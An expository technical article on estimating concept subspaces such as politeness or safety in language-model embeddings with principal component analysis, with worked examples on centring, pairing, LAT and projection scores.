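# Representing behavioural concepts in language-model embeddings with principal-component subspaces: method, residuals and limits

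## Embeddings, directions and the argument for a concept subspace

A language model turns every text it processes into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and computes with them. A concept subspace is a small part of the space of those vectors, usually spanned by a few directions, that researchers take to represent a property of text or behaviour such as politeness, honesty or safety. One way to find such a subspace is to apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the vectors of example texts, which gives the directions along which those vectors vary most. Researchers can then score a new text by how far its vector extends along those directions. The method requires example texts and access to the model's vectors, but no retraining.

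### From a text to a vector

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, represents each token as a vector of d numbers. A stack of layers then updates this vector, with each layer adding its output and mixing in information from other tokens. This running vector is called the residual stream. The value of d varies by model. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studies open models ranging from GPT-2, with 768 numbers per vector and 12 layers, to Mistral Small 3, with 5,120 numbers and 40 layers.

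A text of a hundred tokens therefore produces 4,000 vectors in Mistral Small 3, and the method needs only one. Saglam and colleagues took the vector of the last input token, just before the model generates its first output token. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the vector at that position can depend on the whole text. An activation is a vector from a hidden layer at a stated token position.

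Averaging over tokens is another option. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) represents a document as the mean of fixed word vectors, so words and documents share one space and a researcher can check which words lie furthest along a direction. BERT, an older model that processes a whole passage at once, has a special token that represents the passage. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) uses that token's vector. Sentence-embedding models such as SBERT are trained to place sentences of similar meaning close together. "Embedding" refers to the output of any of these procedures.

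### Directions, subspaces and projection

A direction is a vector u of length one. A text's coordinate along u is the dot product x · u, where x is the text's vector minus the average vector of a reference set. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If u runs from rude to polite, the coordinate is positive for texts politer than the average and negative for ruder ones.

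Several directions span a subspace, which contains every vector that one can make by scaling and adding them. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, define a subspace by k unit vectors at right angles to one another. To project a vector onto the subspace, they multiply each direction by the vector's coordinate along that direction and add the results. If the k directions are the columns of a matrix U, the projection of x is Px, where P = UUᵀ. Projecting a second time changes nothing, so P² = P. The remainder, x − Px, is the residual component, which is different from the residual stream.

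Suppose embeddings had three entries rather than thousands. Take the centred vector x = (2, 1, 2) and the plane spanned by u₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and u₂ = (0, 0, 1). The matrix P then has rows (0.36, 0.48, 0), (0.48, 0.64, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

- The coordinates are x · u₁ = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 and x · u₂ = 2.
- The projection is 2u₁ + 2u₂ = (1.2, 1.6, 2).
- The residual component is (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is at right angles to the plane.
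- The squared lengths add up: 9 for x, 8 for the projection and 1 for the residual.

The projection is the point on the plane directly below x, and the length of the residual is the height of x above the plane. If the subspace consisted of u₁ alone, the projection would shrink to (1.2, 1.6, 0), with a squared length of 4, and the residual would account for the remaining 5 of x's squared length.

All of this requires a way to measure lengths and angles, but a language model's training does not determine which one is right. The model's next-token probabilities depend on dot products between the text's final vector and an output vector for each token. Multiplying all the text vectors by an invertible matrix A and all the output vectors by the inverse transpose of A leaves every prediction unchanged but generally changes the angles between texts. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large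 Language Models* (2024) describes it as a little surprising that ordinary Euclidean geometry sometimes reflects meaning anyway. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that ranking directions by variance, as PCA does, requires a measure of length, whereas subtracting the average of one group of texts from the average of another does not.

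### Politeness and safety as test cases

A behavioural concept is a property of how a text or a model behaves that people can label, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes concepts, such as truthfulness and morality, from functions, which are processes a model carries out, such as lying or power-seeking. Both are behavioural concepts by the definition above.

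Few behavioural concepts can be reduced to single words. Nguyen and Leng (2025) observe in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Even a simple word pair is ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ not only in gender but also in initial letter and playing-card rank.

Politeness depends largely on wording, so a writer can change it while keeping the content nearly fixed. "Send me the file" and "Could you send me the file when you have a moment?" make the same request. A writer could produce hundreds of such pairs, each meant to differ only in politeness. The match is never perfect, because the polite version is usually longer and elaborate courtesy can be sarcastic.

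Safety depends mostly on content and context. A careful parent and someone who wants to make a toxic gas may use the same words to ask which cleaning products one should never mix. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied a related concept, moral acceptability, by asking 29 students yes-or-no questions about 117 actions. Some actions were bare verbs such as "kill", and others were longer phrases such as "kill time". The added context changed the students' judgements significantly.

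Matched pairs are also harder to write for safety than for politeness, because turning a harmless request into a dangerous one usually changes its subject. "Unsafe" is a loose category, and instructions for fraud share little vocabulary with encouragement of self-harm. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) note in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that many concepts, such as whether a text is about an animal, have no natural opposite. A supposed politeness subspace may therefore capture "please" and sentence length, while a supposed safety subspace may capture topic.

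### From gender in word vectors to the behaviour of models

The method began with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Researchers had noticed that differences between these vectors could express relations, so that "man" minus "woman" was close to "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted a direction for gender so they could measure and remove gender stereotypes in the vectors. They used 300-dimensional vectors that the word2vec algorithm had learned from Google News articles.

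The vectors "she" minus "he" and "grandmother" minus "grandfather" are not parallel, so gender is not a constant offset between paired words. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the pairs' different associations, words with several senses (one can grandfather a regulation), and noise in word counts from a finite body of text. They therefore ran PCA on the differences for ten pairs, and one component explained most of the variance. For ten random vectors, averaged over 1,000 draws, the variance explained fell only gradually from one component to the next, so chance alone would not produce such a dominant component. They took the top component as the gender direction g and split each word vector into its projection onto g and a remainder.

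They also had some evidence, though only for single words, that positions along a gender axis reflect people's judgements. When they projected occupation words onto the simpler "she" minus "he" direction, the positions correlated moderately with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was (a rank correlation of 0.51).

*BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019) applied PCA to embeddings of short phrases about actions and treated the top component as a moral direction. In the 2021 version, Schramowski and colleagues placed verbs in question templates such as "Should I lie?" and averaged the SBERT embeddings over the templates. They found it difficult to pair acceptable actions with unacceptable ones, so they used sets of positive, neutral and negative actions instead. The change matters because subtracting one member of a matched pair from the other cancels much of what the two share,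 whereas a set of unpaired actions keeps all its differences in subject matter.

The first component explained 25.64% of the variance, which the paper describes as the majority, though it is about a quarter. The paper's main evidence for the direction is the correlation between the scores and human judgements. With a different encoder, the top two components explained 12.11% and 7.86%, and no single direction stood out. The embedding method also mattered in later work. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) compared averaged token vectors with the output of sentence-embedding models and concluded that agreement with human ratings "requires semantic sentence representations".

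Zou and colleagues then applied the approach to the hidden activations of large language models to study honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and it remains in use. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examines the top ten components of a sycophancy subspace by finding the tokens each one promotes. The directions promote words related to reasoning and precision at one end, and words of agreement mixed with code fragments that have no clear link to sycophancy at the other. The paper concludes that the subspace captures the signal "alongside noise".

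### The linear representation hypothesis

The reason to expect any of this to work is the linear representation hypothesis. In the informal version that Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, it is the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in some representation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set out three readings that go back to that work:

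- The differences between matched pairs all lie in one shared subspace.
- A linear classifier can recover the concept from the vector.
- Adding a fixed vector to the representation changes the concept in the model's output.

The PCA method relies most directly on the shared subspace. The other two readings also differ from each other, because a classifier may recover information that the model never uses to produce its output.

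The hypothesis has some theoretical support. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* uses a simplified model in which contexts and next tokens share underlying concepts, and proves that learning the next-token probabilities leads to linear representations of those concepts. Lee and colleagues caution that proofs of this kind cover only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. In one study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, linear methods worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. Saglam and colleagues, however, found that scientific topics became easier to separate towards the final layers.

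The hypothesis looks false as a claim about every concept. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. But a circle fits in a plane, and Yao and colleagues stress that a linear feature may have k dimensions rather than one, so this counterexample is stronger evidence against single directions than against subspaces. If the hypothesis covers only some concepts, it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed case is not one of them.

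Lee and colleagues would therefore tie each claim to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. An experiment on a model that had learned the board game Othello shows how much a concept's definition can matter. Linear classifiers that told black stones from white reached 62–75% accuracy, but those that told "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99%. By analogy, "mentions something dangerous" and "asks for help with something dangerous" might behave quite differently, although both could be called safety.

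### The argument in six premises

Even if the hypothesis holds for politeness in a given model, and suitable directions therefore exist, PCA may not find them. PCA ranks directions by variance and uses labels only through the choice and pairing of examples. Naowarat and colleagues left ordinary PCA out of their comparison of subspace estimators for this reason. In their view, it may reveal an interpretable subspace after the fact, but it cannot analyse a concept chosen in advance. Inferring that a text has the concept because it projects strongly onto the subspace requires six premises.

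1. **A difference in the concept shifts embeddings in roughly the same linear directions across texts.** Making a request for a file more polite and making a complaint about a meal more polite should move the two embeddings in similar ways.

2. **Those directions dominate the variance of the data given to PCA.** A politeness direction could exist and still come twentieth in the ranking, if the examples varied more in topic, length or format. Such differences, which have nothing to do with the concept, are nuisance variation.

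3. **The size of a new text's projection tracks how much of the concept it has.** The premise concerns texts outside the original examples, and it asks for more than a division into two groups. Of two polite requests, the politer should extend further towards the polite end.

4. **Little information about the concept lies outside the subspace.** Naowarat and colleagues measure this with classifiers. Retention is the accuracy with which a classifier predicts the concept from inside the subspace, and leakage is the accuracy from outside it. Without this premise, a weak projection would be poor evidence that a text lacks the concept.

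5. **Other wording and other examples would yield the same subspace.** Two researchers who each wrote their own polite and rude texts should arrive at nearly the same directions. Otherwise each has a subspace for a particular collection of texts, and neither can speak of "the" politeness subspace of the model.

6. **The subspace carries this concept and not others.** If formality also moved texts along the politeness directions, a stiff but rude letter could score as polite. Naowarat and colleagues test for such overlap by training a classifier for a second concept inside the subspace, where it should do badly, and another outside it, where it should do about as well as on the full embedding.

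## Estimating the subspace with principal component analysis

Karl Pearson developed principal component analysis (PCA) in 1901, and Harold Hotelling named it in the 1930s (*Quasicyclic Principal Component Analysis*, 2025). PCA ranks directions by variance alone, so whether they relate to politeness depends on the vectors a researcher feeds in. Those vectors differ considerably between papers that report using PCA.

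### The algorithm

For a collection of polite and rude texts, the steps are as follows.

1. Collect n texts and label each one polite or rude.
2. Choose a layer and a token position, and record one vector of d numbers for each text.
3. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix with n rows and d columns.
4. Centre the matrix by subtracting the average row from every row. Call the result X.
5. Compute the singular value decomposition X = WSVᵀ, which writes a matrix as a product of three simpler ones. The columns of V are the principal directions, which have length one and lie at right angles to one another. The diagonal matrix S holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, one for each direction.
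6. Keep the first k columns of V. They form the matrix U in the projection P = UUᵀ.
7. Use the labels to decide which end of each direction counts as polite.

The variance of the texts' coordinates along the jth direction is sⱼ²/n, where sⱼ is the jth singular value. Dividing sⱼ² by the sum of all the squared singular values gives the share of the total variance that this direction explains. The principal directions are also the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ = XᵀX/n, which records how the entries of the vectors vary together. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Here each eigenvalue equals the variance along its direction.

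The number of texts limits how many directions PCA can find. After centring, 128 texts leave at most 127 directions with any variance, even when the model's vectors have 5,120 numbers each. The subspace can also contain only contrasts that appear in the texts. A later section covers how many of the available directions to keep.

Centring is standard because the vectors may share a large common part. *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026) explains, for a regression problem, that without centring the average level would dominate the first component. For pooled embeddings, the average is what polite and rude texts have in common, so subtracting it does no harm. For differences between paired texts, the average has a different meaning, and subtracting it can make the estimated subspace much worse, as the section on centring below shows.

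The last step is necessary because a direction v and its opposite −v fit the data equally well. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework, computes the average coordinates of the positive and negative examples and reverses v if the negative average is higher. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a majority vote over labelled examples, taken separately at each layer. Neither rule ensures that v is related to the concept. If polite and rude texts have almost the same coordinates along the third component, their labels will still determine its sign, but a few different examples could reverse it.

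### Four kinds of input

Suppose each vector has only two entries, the first for politeness and the second for length. A long polite text is at (3, 5), a short polite text at (3, 1), a long rude text at (1, 5) and a short rude text at (1, 1). These four points show that PCA can return length, politeness or nothing, depending on the input.

Some researchers apply PCA to positive examples only. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) do this in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models towards them. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive. They subtract the average of the positive vectors and take the first component of what remains. They use a vector for every token, so differences between tokens within a response also add to the variance. For politeness, this method finds how polite texts differ from each other, because subtracting the average removes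 whatever makes them all polite.

*Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) gives an example of such components, though its method has a different aim. It samples 30 responses to the same prompt, takes the top two components of their activations and has an automatic judge label them as axes of style. This is a sensible way to discover how a model's answers vary, but a researcher looking for politeness in particular would find it only by chance, because nothing in the prompt is meant to elicit it.

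Pooling polite and rude texts gives PCA data that vary in politeness, but the texts also differ in other ways, and PCA ranks all these differences by variance. In the four-text example, length has a variance of 4 and politeness a variance of 1, so the first component is length.

A third construction is to subtract each rude text's vector from that of its polite counterpart and run PCA on the differences. If the long texts form one pair and the short texts another, both differences are (2, 0) because length cancels.

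One can also average the embeddings in each class and run PCA on the averages. Naowarat and colleagues call this centroid PCA and count it as a supervised estimator because it uses the label of every text. With two classes, the only component is the direction of the line between the two averages. With more classes, such as several levels of politeness, the averages can span more directions.

| Input to PCA | Vectors in the example | First component |
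|---|---|---|
| Polite texts only | (3, 5), (3, 1) | Length |
| Both classes pooled | All four | Length |
| Pair differences, centred | (2, 0), (2, 0) | None, since nothing varies |
| Pair differences, not centred | (2, 0), (2, 0) | Politeness |
| Class means | (3, 3), (1, 3) | Politeness |

### Linear artificial tomography

The best-known method for language models is linear artificial tomography (LAT), which Zou and colleagues named by analogy with brain scanning. It combines PCA on differences with a prompt that focuses the model on the concept.

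The researcher inserts each example text, or stimulus, into a template. The template contains an instruction to consider the amount of the concept in the text, then the text itself, then an unfinished sentence about that amount. For politeness, it might read: "Consider the amount of politeness in this message: Could you send me the file when you have a moment? The amount of politeness is". By default, LAT records the vector at the last token, where the model predicts the missing word. For models that read a passage all at once, the template ends with the stimulus, and LAT takes the vector from the word that names the concept.

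Zou and colleagues adapted the wording to each task, asking about the happiness of a scenario to study utility and the acceptability of an action to study morality. They report that striking stimuli alone do not guarantee a clear response in the activations. The stimuli did not need labels, and the model itself could generate them.

Functions, such as lying, need a different template because the model has to carry out the process. The researcher writes two prompts, for example one that tells the model to pretend to be honest and one that tells it to pretend to be dishonest, and follows both with the same response. LAT cuts the response off after each token and records the vector at that token under both prompts. A 40-token response yields 40 pairs of vectors. Within each pair, the response text is identical and only the instruction differs.

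A prompt template for politeness could either ask the model how polite a message is or instruct it to be polite. The resulting directions may differ, because recognising politeness and producing it are different tasks.

LAT then turns the vectors into a direction:

1. Arrange the stimuli in pairs. Ideally one member is positive and the other negative, though Zou and colleagues report that random unlabelled pairs also work.
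2. Subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and scale the difference to length one.
3. For functions, reverse the sign of every second difference, so that half run from honest to dishonest and half the other way.
4. Run PCA on the differences and keep only the first component, the "reading vector" v.
5. Choose the sign of v by checking the scores against labels.

The paper's main text gives 5 to 128 as the typical number of stimuli, but the appendix gives the same range for the number of pairs. To score a new text, LAT puts it into the same template, reads the vector h at the same position, normalises it with the parameters from training and computes the dot product h · v.

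Zou and colleagues tested the procedure on pairs of event descriptions in which one event was more probable or riskier than the other. They extracted each direction from 50 pairs, used 25 more to choose the layer, and then predicted that the higher-scoring description in each test pair was the more probable or riskier one. The predictions were correct for 92.6% of pairs for probability and 90.7% for risk. LAT's accuracy was 81.0% on their utility dataset, 85.0% on morality and 72.5% on power.

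These results show that the first component can represent a concept well. They depended on labels more than the term "unsupervised" suggests, because labels were used to choose the sign and the layer. Methods that also use labels to find the direction can do much better. On one test of hallucination detection in Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues' *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), LAT reached 77.3%, while logistic regression on a single layer reached 92.8%.

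The prompt template may be much of the reason PCA recovers politeness. PCA is not designed to isolate politeness, but a prompt that makes the model's next word depend on politeness should increase politeness's share of the variance at that token. The share needed for PCA to recover it can be derived algebraically.

### When the first component is the concept

Suppose a share p of the texts is polite, with average vector μ₊, and the rest are rude, with average vector μ₋. Let g = μ₊ − μ₋ be the gap between the two averages. The average of all the texts is μ = pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋, so the polite average is μ + (1 − p)g and the rude average is μ − pg.

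The total covariance is the average covariance within the classes, Σ_w, plus the covariance that comes from the distance between the class averages. The latter is

p(1 − p)²ggᵀ + (1 − p)p²ggᵀ = p(1 − p)ggᵀ,

and so

Σ = Σ_w + p(1 − p)ggᵀ.

The matrix ggᵀ adds variance along the gap and none at right angles to it, and it is the only term that reflects the difference between polite and rude texts. Everything else that affects PCA is in Σ_w, which describes the variation among polite texts and among rude texts.

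Suppose that half the texts are polite and that the means of the polite and other texts are 2 apart along a politeness axis. Within each class, the variance is 0.25 along that axis and 3 along a separate style axis. The gap between the means adds ½ × ½ × 2² = 1 to the variance along the politeness axis, bringing it to 1.25, which is still less than the 3 along the style axis. The first component therefore lies along the style axis, and a text's position on it can't be used to tell whether the text is polite.

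Yet politeness is easy to read from these vectors. The standard deviation within each class is 0.5 along the politeness axis, so the two averages are four standard deviations apart. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution, a threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify only about 2% of the texts. PCA can still miss a concept that a classifier detects easily, because the classifier's accuracy depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread along the same axis, while PCA's ability to find that axis depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread along other axes.

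Politeness would come first if the gap exceeded about 3.3. Choosing examples with less variety in style would also help, as would balancing the classes, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. With one polite text in ten, the gap contributes 0.36 to the variance instead of 1. Keeping two components would also capture politeness here, but only because the example has two axes. Among thousands of axes, politeness could rank much lower.

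In practice, style and politeness rarely separate so neatly. Suppose the second axis now stands for length and the polite texts are also longer on average, so the gap is (2, 1). The first component becomes roughly (0.23, 0.97). It still mostly follows length, but polite texts now score about 1.43 higher on it than rude ones, and length accounts for about two-thirds of that difference. Someone who checked the component against the labels would find a correlation and might conclude that it measures politeness, when it mostly measures length.

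Some researchers change the quantity that the method maximises. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) looks for directions along which the target class varies a lot relative to a typical nuisance class. A weight r sets how heavily the nuisance variation counts against a direction. The vectors are centred on the average of the class averages, so that a large class does not pull the centre towards itself. This addresses the problem directly but needs labelled classes that represent the nuisance well.

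### What pairing contributes

PCA on differences sounds as if it should escape the problem, but that depends on how the pairs come about. Draw two texts x and y at random from the pooled data, independently of each other. Their difference is zero on average. Its covariance is the sum of the two separate covariances,

E[(x − y)(x − y)ᵀ] = 2Σ.

The matrix 2Σ has the same eigenvectors as Σ, so differences between random pairs have, in expectation, the same principal directions as the pooled texts, with every variance doubled. In the politeness example, the variances are 2.5 and 6 instead of 1.25 and 3, and style still comes first. LAT scales each difference to length one, which reduces the influence of long differences, so the equality is no longer exact. In this example style would still come first, and with normally distributed coordinates it would account for about 60% of the squared length.

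Random pairing therefore cannot explain LAT's success. When LAT works with random pairs, the concept must already have been prominent in the pooled vectors, perhaps because of the template.

Labels help somewhat. If each pair consists of a random polite text and a random rude one, and the average difference is not subtracted, politeness contributes 2 × 0.25 + 2² = 4.5, which is still less than the 6 from style. Matching the pairs helps more. If the style coordinates of the two texts have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 6(1 − ρ). Politeness contributes the most once ρ exceeds 0.25, so even rough matching would be enough here. Perfect matching, with ρ = 1, would remove style completely.

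Safety benefits less from this than politeness does, because its pairs usually differ in subject as well, and that difference survives the subtraction.

Even carefully matched pairs can differ in a systematic way that nobody intended. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, tested several ways of computing a steering vector, which is added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They used seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth-seeking, in a Llama chat model. The two texts in each pair contained the same two-option question, but each ended with the letter of a different answer. Steering with the first component of the pair differences and steering with the first component of the pooled vectors gave average probabilities for the desired answer within half a percentage point of each other on all seven behaviours.

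Pairing gave no benefit in that experiment, possibly because of the answer letters. If the desired answer is A in some questions and B in others, some differences run from B to A and others from A to B. The contrast between the letters then has a large variance, and PCA may select it instead of the behaviour. Im and Li's plot for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, fits this explanation because the desired and undesired answers separate along a direction almost at right angles to the first component.

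### Centring and the order of subtraction

Ordinary PCA begins by subtracting the mean, which causes a problem for matched differences but not for pooled vectors. If every difference runs from rude to polite, the mean difference is the gap g, so PCA subtracts the contrast the researcher wants.

Im and Li give the extreme case, in which making a text polite adds exactly the same vector to every embedding. The differences are then all equal, so centring them reduces them all to zero. The first component is therefore undefined, even though the concept is perfectly linear.

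Centring can put the wrong axis first even in a less extreme case. Suppose the differences have an average of (2, 0), with a variance of 0.25 along the first axis, which is the concept, and 1 along the second. After centring, only the variances count, so the first component is the second axis. If we instead reverse the sign of each difference at random before running PCA, the average becomes zero and centring has nothing to remove. The average squared coordinate is then 0.25 + 2² = 4.25 along the concept axis and still 1 along the other, so the first component is the concept axis.

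Reversing signs works because PCA depends on the products δδᵀ, which are the same for a difference δ and its reverse −δ. Random reversal has the same effect as leaving the differences uncentred. *Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a paper on financial signals, derives the corresponding rule that when the average lies along a principal direction of the uncentred data, centring subtracts the average's squared length from that direction's eigenvalue and leaves the directions at right angles to it unchanged. In the example, the eigenvalue falls from 4.25 to 0.25.

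Whether Im and Li's objection applies thus depends on the order of subtraction. Their formula takes every difference in the same order, from negative to positive. Zou and colleagues reverse every second difference when they study functions, and in Im and Li's extreme case this would recover the shared vector exactly. They also observe that shuffling the pairs before subtraction increases the variance that the components capture. If shuffling changes which member of a pair comes first, the algebra predicts this increase, because the gap then counts as variance.

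*EasySteer* offers both versions. "Diff PCA" applies PCA to the differences, and loses the gap if the PCA routine centres its input, as standard software does. "Center PCA" subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, leaving δ/2 and −δ/2. These average to zero, so centring the input does not remove the gap. "Center PCA" is therefore safer for this purpose, though its name could easily suggest the opposite.

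Several papers centre their differences, including the work on code correctness and *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*. *HeadEdit* (2026) does so by default and examines the drawbacks on When2Tool, a tool-use dataset. There, the centred components may reflect which tool a prompt requires, its arguments and the format of the call, which all vary between prompts. In a Llama model, the average difference lay further from these components than elsewhere.

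*HeadEdit* therefore also tests a "mean-aware" subspace, which takes the average difference as one of its eight directions. This subspace accounts for about 78.9% of the squared length of the raw differences. The paper reports that the choice of subspace also affected steering, and that centring had removed part of a contrast useful for controlling the model. Because the mean-aware subspace includes the average difference by construction, PCA is no longer needed to find the main contrast and only supplies the variation around it.

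PCA on differences can still perform well. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found it the strongest method in its main comparison of steering vectors. The best vectors came from what the paper calls boundary activations, which exclude the answer. When the paper removed the direction found by PCA from steering vectors made by averaging over prompt and answer, steering success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. The first component of the differences clearly mattered for behaviour. Together with Im and Li's results, this suggests that how researchers collect the activations and form the differences can matter as much as the choice of PCA.

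### A readable signal with little variance

In the politeness example, a classifier could detect the concept, but the first component did not capture it. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger found the same pattern in a real model in *Fresh in Memory* (2025). They studied how recently the model had learned something, which is not a behavioural concept. It still suits a test of the second premise, that the concept's directions dominate the variance, because the experimenters controlled the order of training and so knew the correct label for every example.

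They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on six datasets in succession. The datasets were questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, with each name replaced by a random alias so the model could not rely on what it had already learned. They then gave the model new questions, such as what an alias means, and recorded its activations. A linear classifier could tell aliases in the first dataset from aliases in the sixth with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases it had not been trained on.

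Krasheninnikov and colleagues applied ordinary PCA to the pooled activations in a simpler version of the experiment with two training stages. At the last token in layer 13 of 16, the first component explained less than 7% of the variance, the second less than 6%, and the first ten together less than 30%. When they plotted the activations on the top two components, the earlier and later aliases overlapped completely. They concluded that the signal lies in low-variance directions.

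The 90% figure comes from the six-stage experiment, so it does not describe the activations in that plot. But the two-stage model also contained the information. After further fine-tuning, it could name the correct stage for 79.8% of aliases it had not seen during that fine-tuning. The test question was worded the same way for every alias, so most of the variance probably came from the aliases themselves. A more careful template would not remove this nuisance variation.

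The plot covers only the first two components. It rules out a recency signal of any size in those two, but it cannot show how much of the signal a subspace of ten or fifty components would contain. The general conclusion that the classifier's direction is at right angles to all the dominant ones is slightly stronger than the plot supports.

PCA on the class means gave very different results. In the experiment with six stages, Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged the activations for each stage and ran PCA on the six averages, which lay along a slight curve. The first component explained 72% of the variance among the averages and the second 10.4%. Together they explained 82.4% of that variance, but only 1.13% of the variance of the individual activations. The signal is the same in both cases, but averaging over thousands of aliases removed nearly all the other variation. A high share of explained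 variance therefore means little unless a paper states what data went into the PCA.

*From Stories to Features* (2026), however, provides some evidence that concepts do not generally lie along the directions where activations vary least. It measured how much activations vary from token to token along about 1,000 directions per block of a model, using 32 stories not used to construct the directions. Activations varied more along its 64 concept vectors, which it built from differences between averages, than along random directions.

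But a plane can hold much more variance than random directions and still be missing from the top principal components. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers per vector, so two average directions would hold about 0.1% of the variance. The recency plane holds 1.13%, more than ten times as much, yet a researcher who kept the top two components of the pooled activations would still have missed it.

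## Scoring new text by its projection

"Projection magnitude" can mean several different numbers, so whether Premise 3 holds, that the size of a text's projection tracks how much of the concept it has, depends first on which number one means. A polite text and a rude one can have projections of the same length, and a different reference mean can make the rude one score far higher. People often take the premise for granted. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which gives a language-model agent a set of interpretability tools, tells the agent to read the sign of a score as the side of the concept a text leans towards, and its magnitude as "how strongly" it leans.

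### Four scores and one example

Let h be the embedding of a new text, μ the reference mean, x = h − μ the centred vector and v₁, …, vₖ the directions of the subspace. Four scores are in common use:

- The signed coordinate along one direction is zⱼ = x · vⱼ, which can take any value.
- The length of the projection is √(z₁² + … + zₖ²), which is never negative.
- The energy ratio is the squared length of the projection divided by the squared length of x. It lies between 0 and 1.
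- The cosine with one direction is zⱼ divided by the length of x. It lies between −1 and 1.

With a single direction, the energy ratio is the square of the cosine. With several, it is the sum of the squared cosines.

Suppose the embedding space has three axes, the first two span the subspace, and the first runs from rude to polite. A polite text is at (3, 0, 4) and a rude one at (−3, 0, 4), so both vectors have length 5. The table lists their scores and those of a few variants.

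| Vector h | Mean μ | First coordinate | Projection length | Energy ratio | Cosine with first axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, (3, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Rude, (−3, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 0) | −3 | 3 | 0.36 | −0.60 |
| Polite, doubled, (6, 0, 8) | (0, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Polite, larger residual, (3, 0, 8) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Second axis only, (0, 3, 4) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0.36 | 0 |
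| Polite, (3, 0, 4) | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Rude, (−3, 0, 4) | (2, 0, 0) | −5 | 5 | 0.61 | −0.78 |

The first two rows have opposite coordinates but the same length and energy ratio, because squaring removes the sign. Neither measure distinguishes politeness from rudeness without separate information about the sign. The two measures also don't distinguish either row from the text at (0, 3, 4), which is neither polite nor rude.

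Giving the length the sign of the first coordinate only partly solves the problem. A text at (0.1, 3, 4) would then score about 3 and one at (−0.1, 3, 4) about −3, although the two texts hardly differ in politeness.

Doubling a vector doubles its coordinate and its projection length but leaves the ratio and the cosine unchanged. Enlarging only the residual changes the ratio and the cosine but not the coordinate or the projection length. In the fourth row, the coordinate is still 3, but the ratio has dropped from 0.36 to 0.12. A low ratio can therefore mean that a text has little politeness or that it has a lot of something else, such as an unusual subject.

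Changing the mean shifts every text's coordinate along a given direction by the same amount, here −2, so the order of the texts stays the same and only the threshold has to move. With the energy ratio, the order can change. When the mean is at (2, 0, 0), the polite text's ratio falls to 0.06 and the rude text's rises to 0.61. The ratio now separates the two only because the mean is closer to one of them, and a mean at (−2, 0, 0) would reverse the result.

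An unsigned score may be reasonable for a concept without a natural opposite. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) estimate subspaces from unsafe phrases in the text encoders of image generators. They measure how much of a phrase lies in the unsafe subspace, which doesn't require an opposite pole, and call the average energy ratio of a set of phrases its "coverage". However, they do not subtract a mean, so harmless phrases may have high ratios merely because of what all embeddings share.

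### Dividing by the length of the vector

The cosine differs from the coordinate only in ignoring the length of the whole vector. This would be a mistake if the length held information about the concept.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this on seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used one dataset on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each model and dataset, they trained one linear classifier on the full activation, one on the activation scaled to unit length, and one on the length alone.

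The length alone distinguished the two classes with accuracies between 45% and 58%, close to chance. The full activations gave accuracies between 58% and 93%. Scaling them to length one, which discards the length, changed the accuracy by less than a percentage point in all 28 combinations.

That result applies only to the length of the whole activation, not to the length of its projection onto a concept subspace. In the table above, the text at (0, 0, 5) would have the same total length as the polite text but a projection of zero. The datasets also sort texts into two classes, so the experiment could not show whether strongly positive reviews have longer vectors than mildly positive ones.

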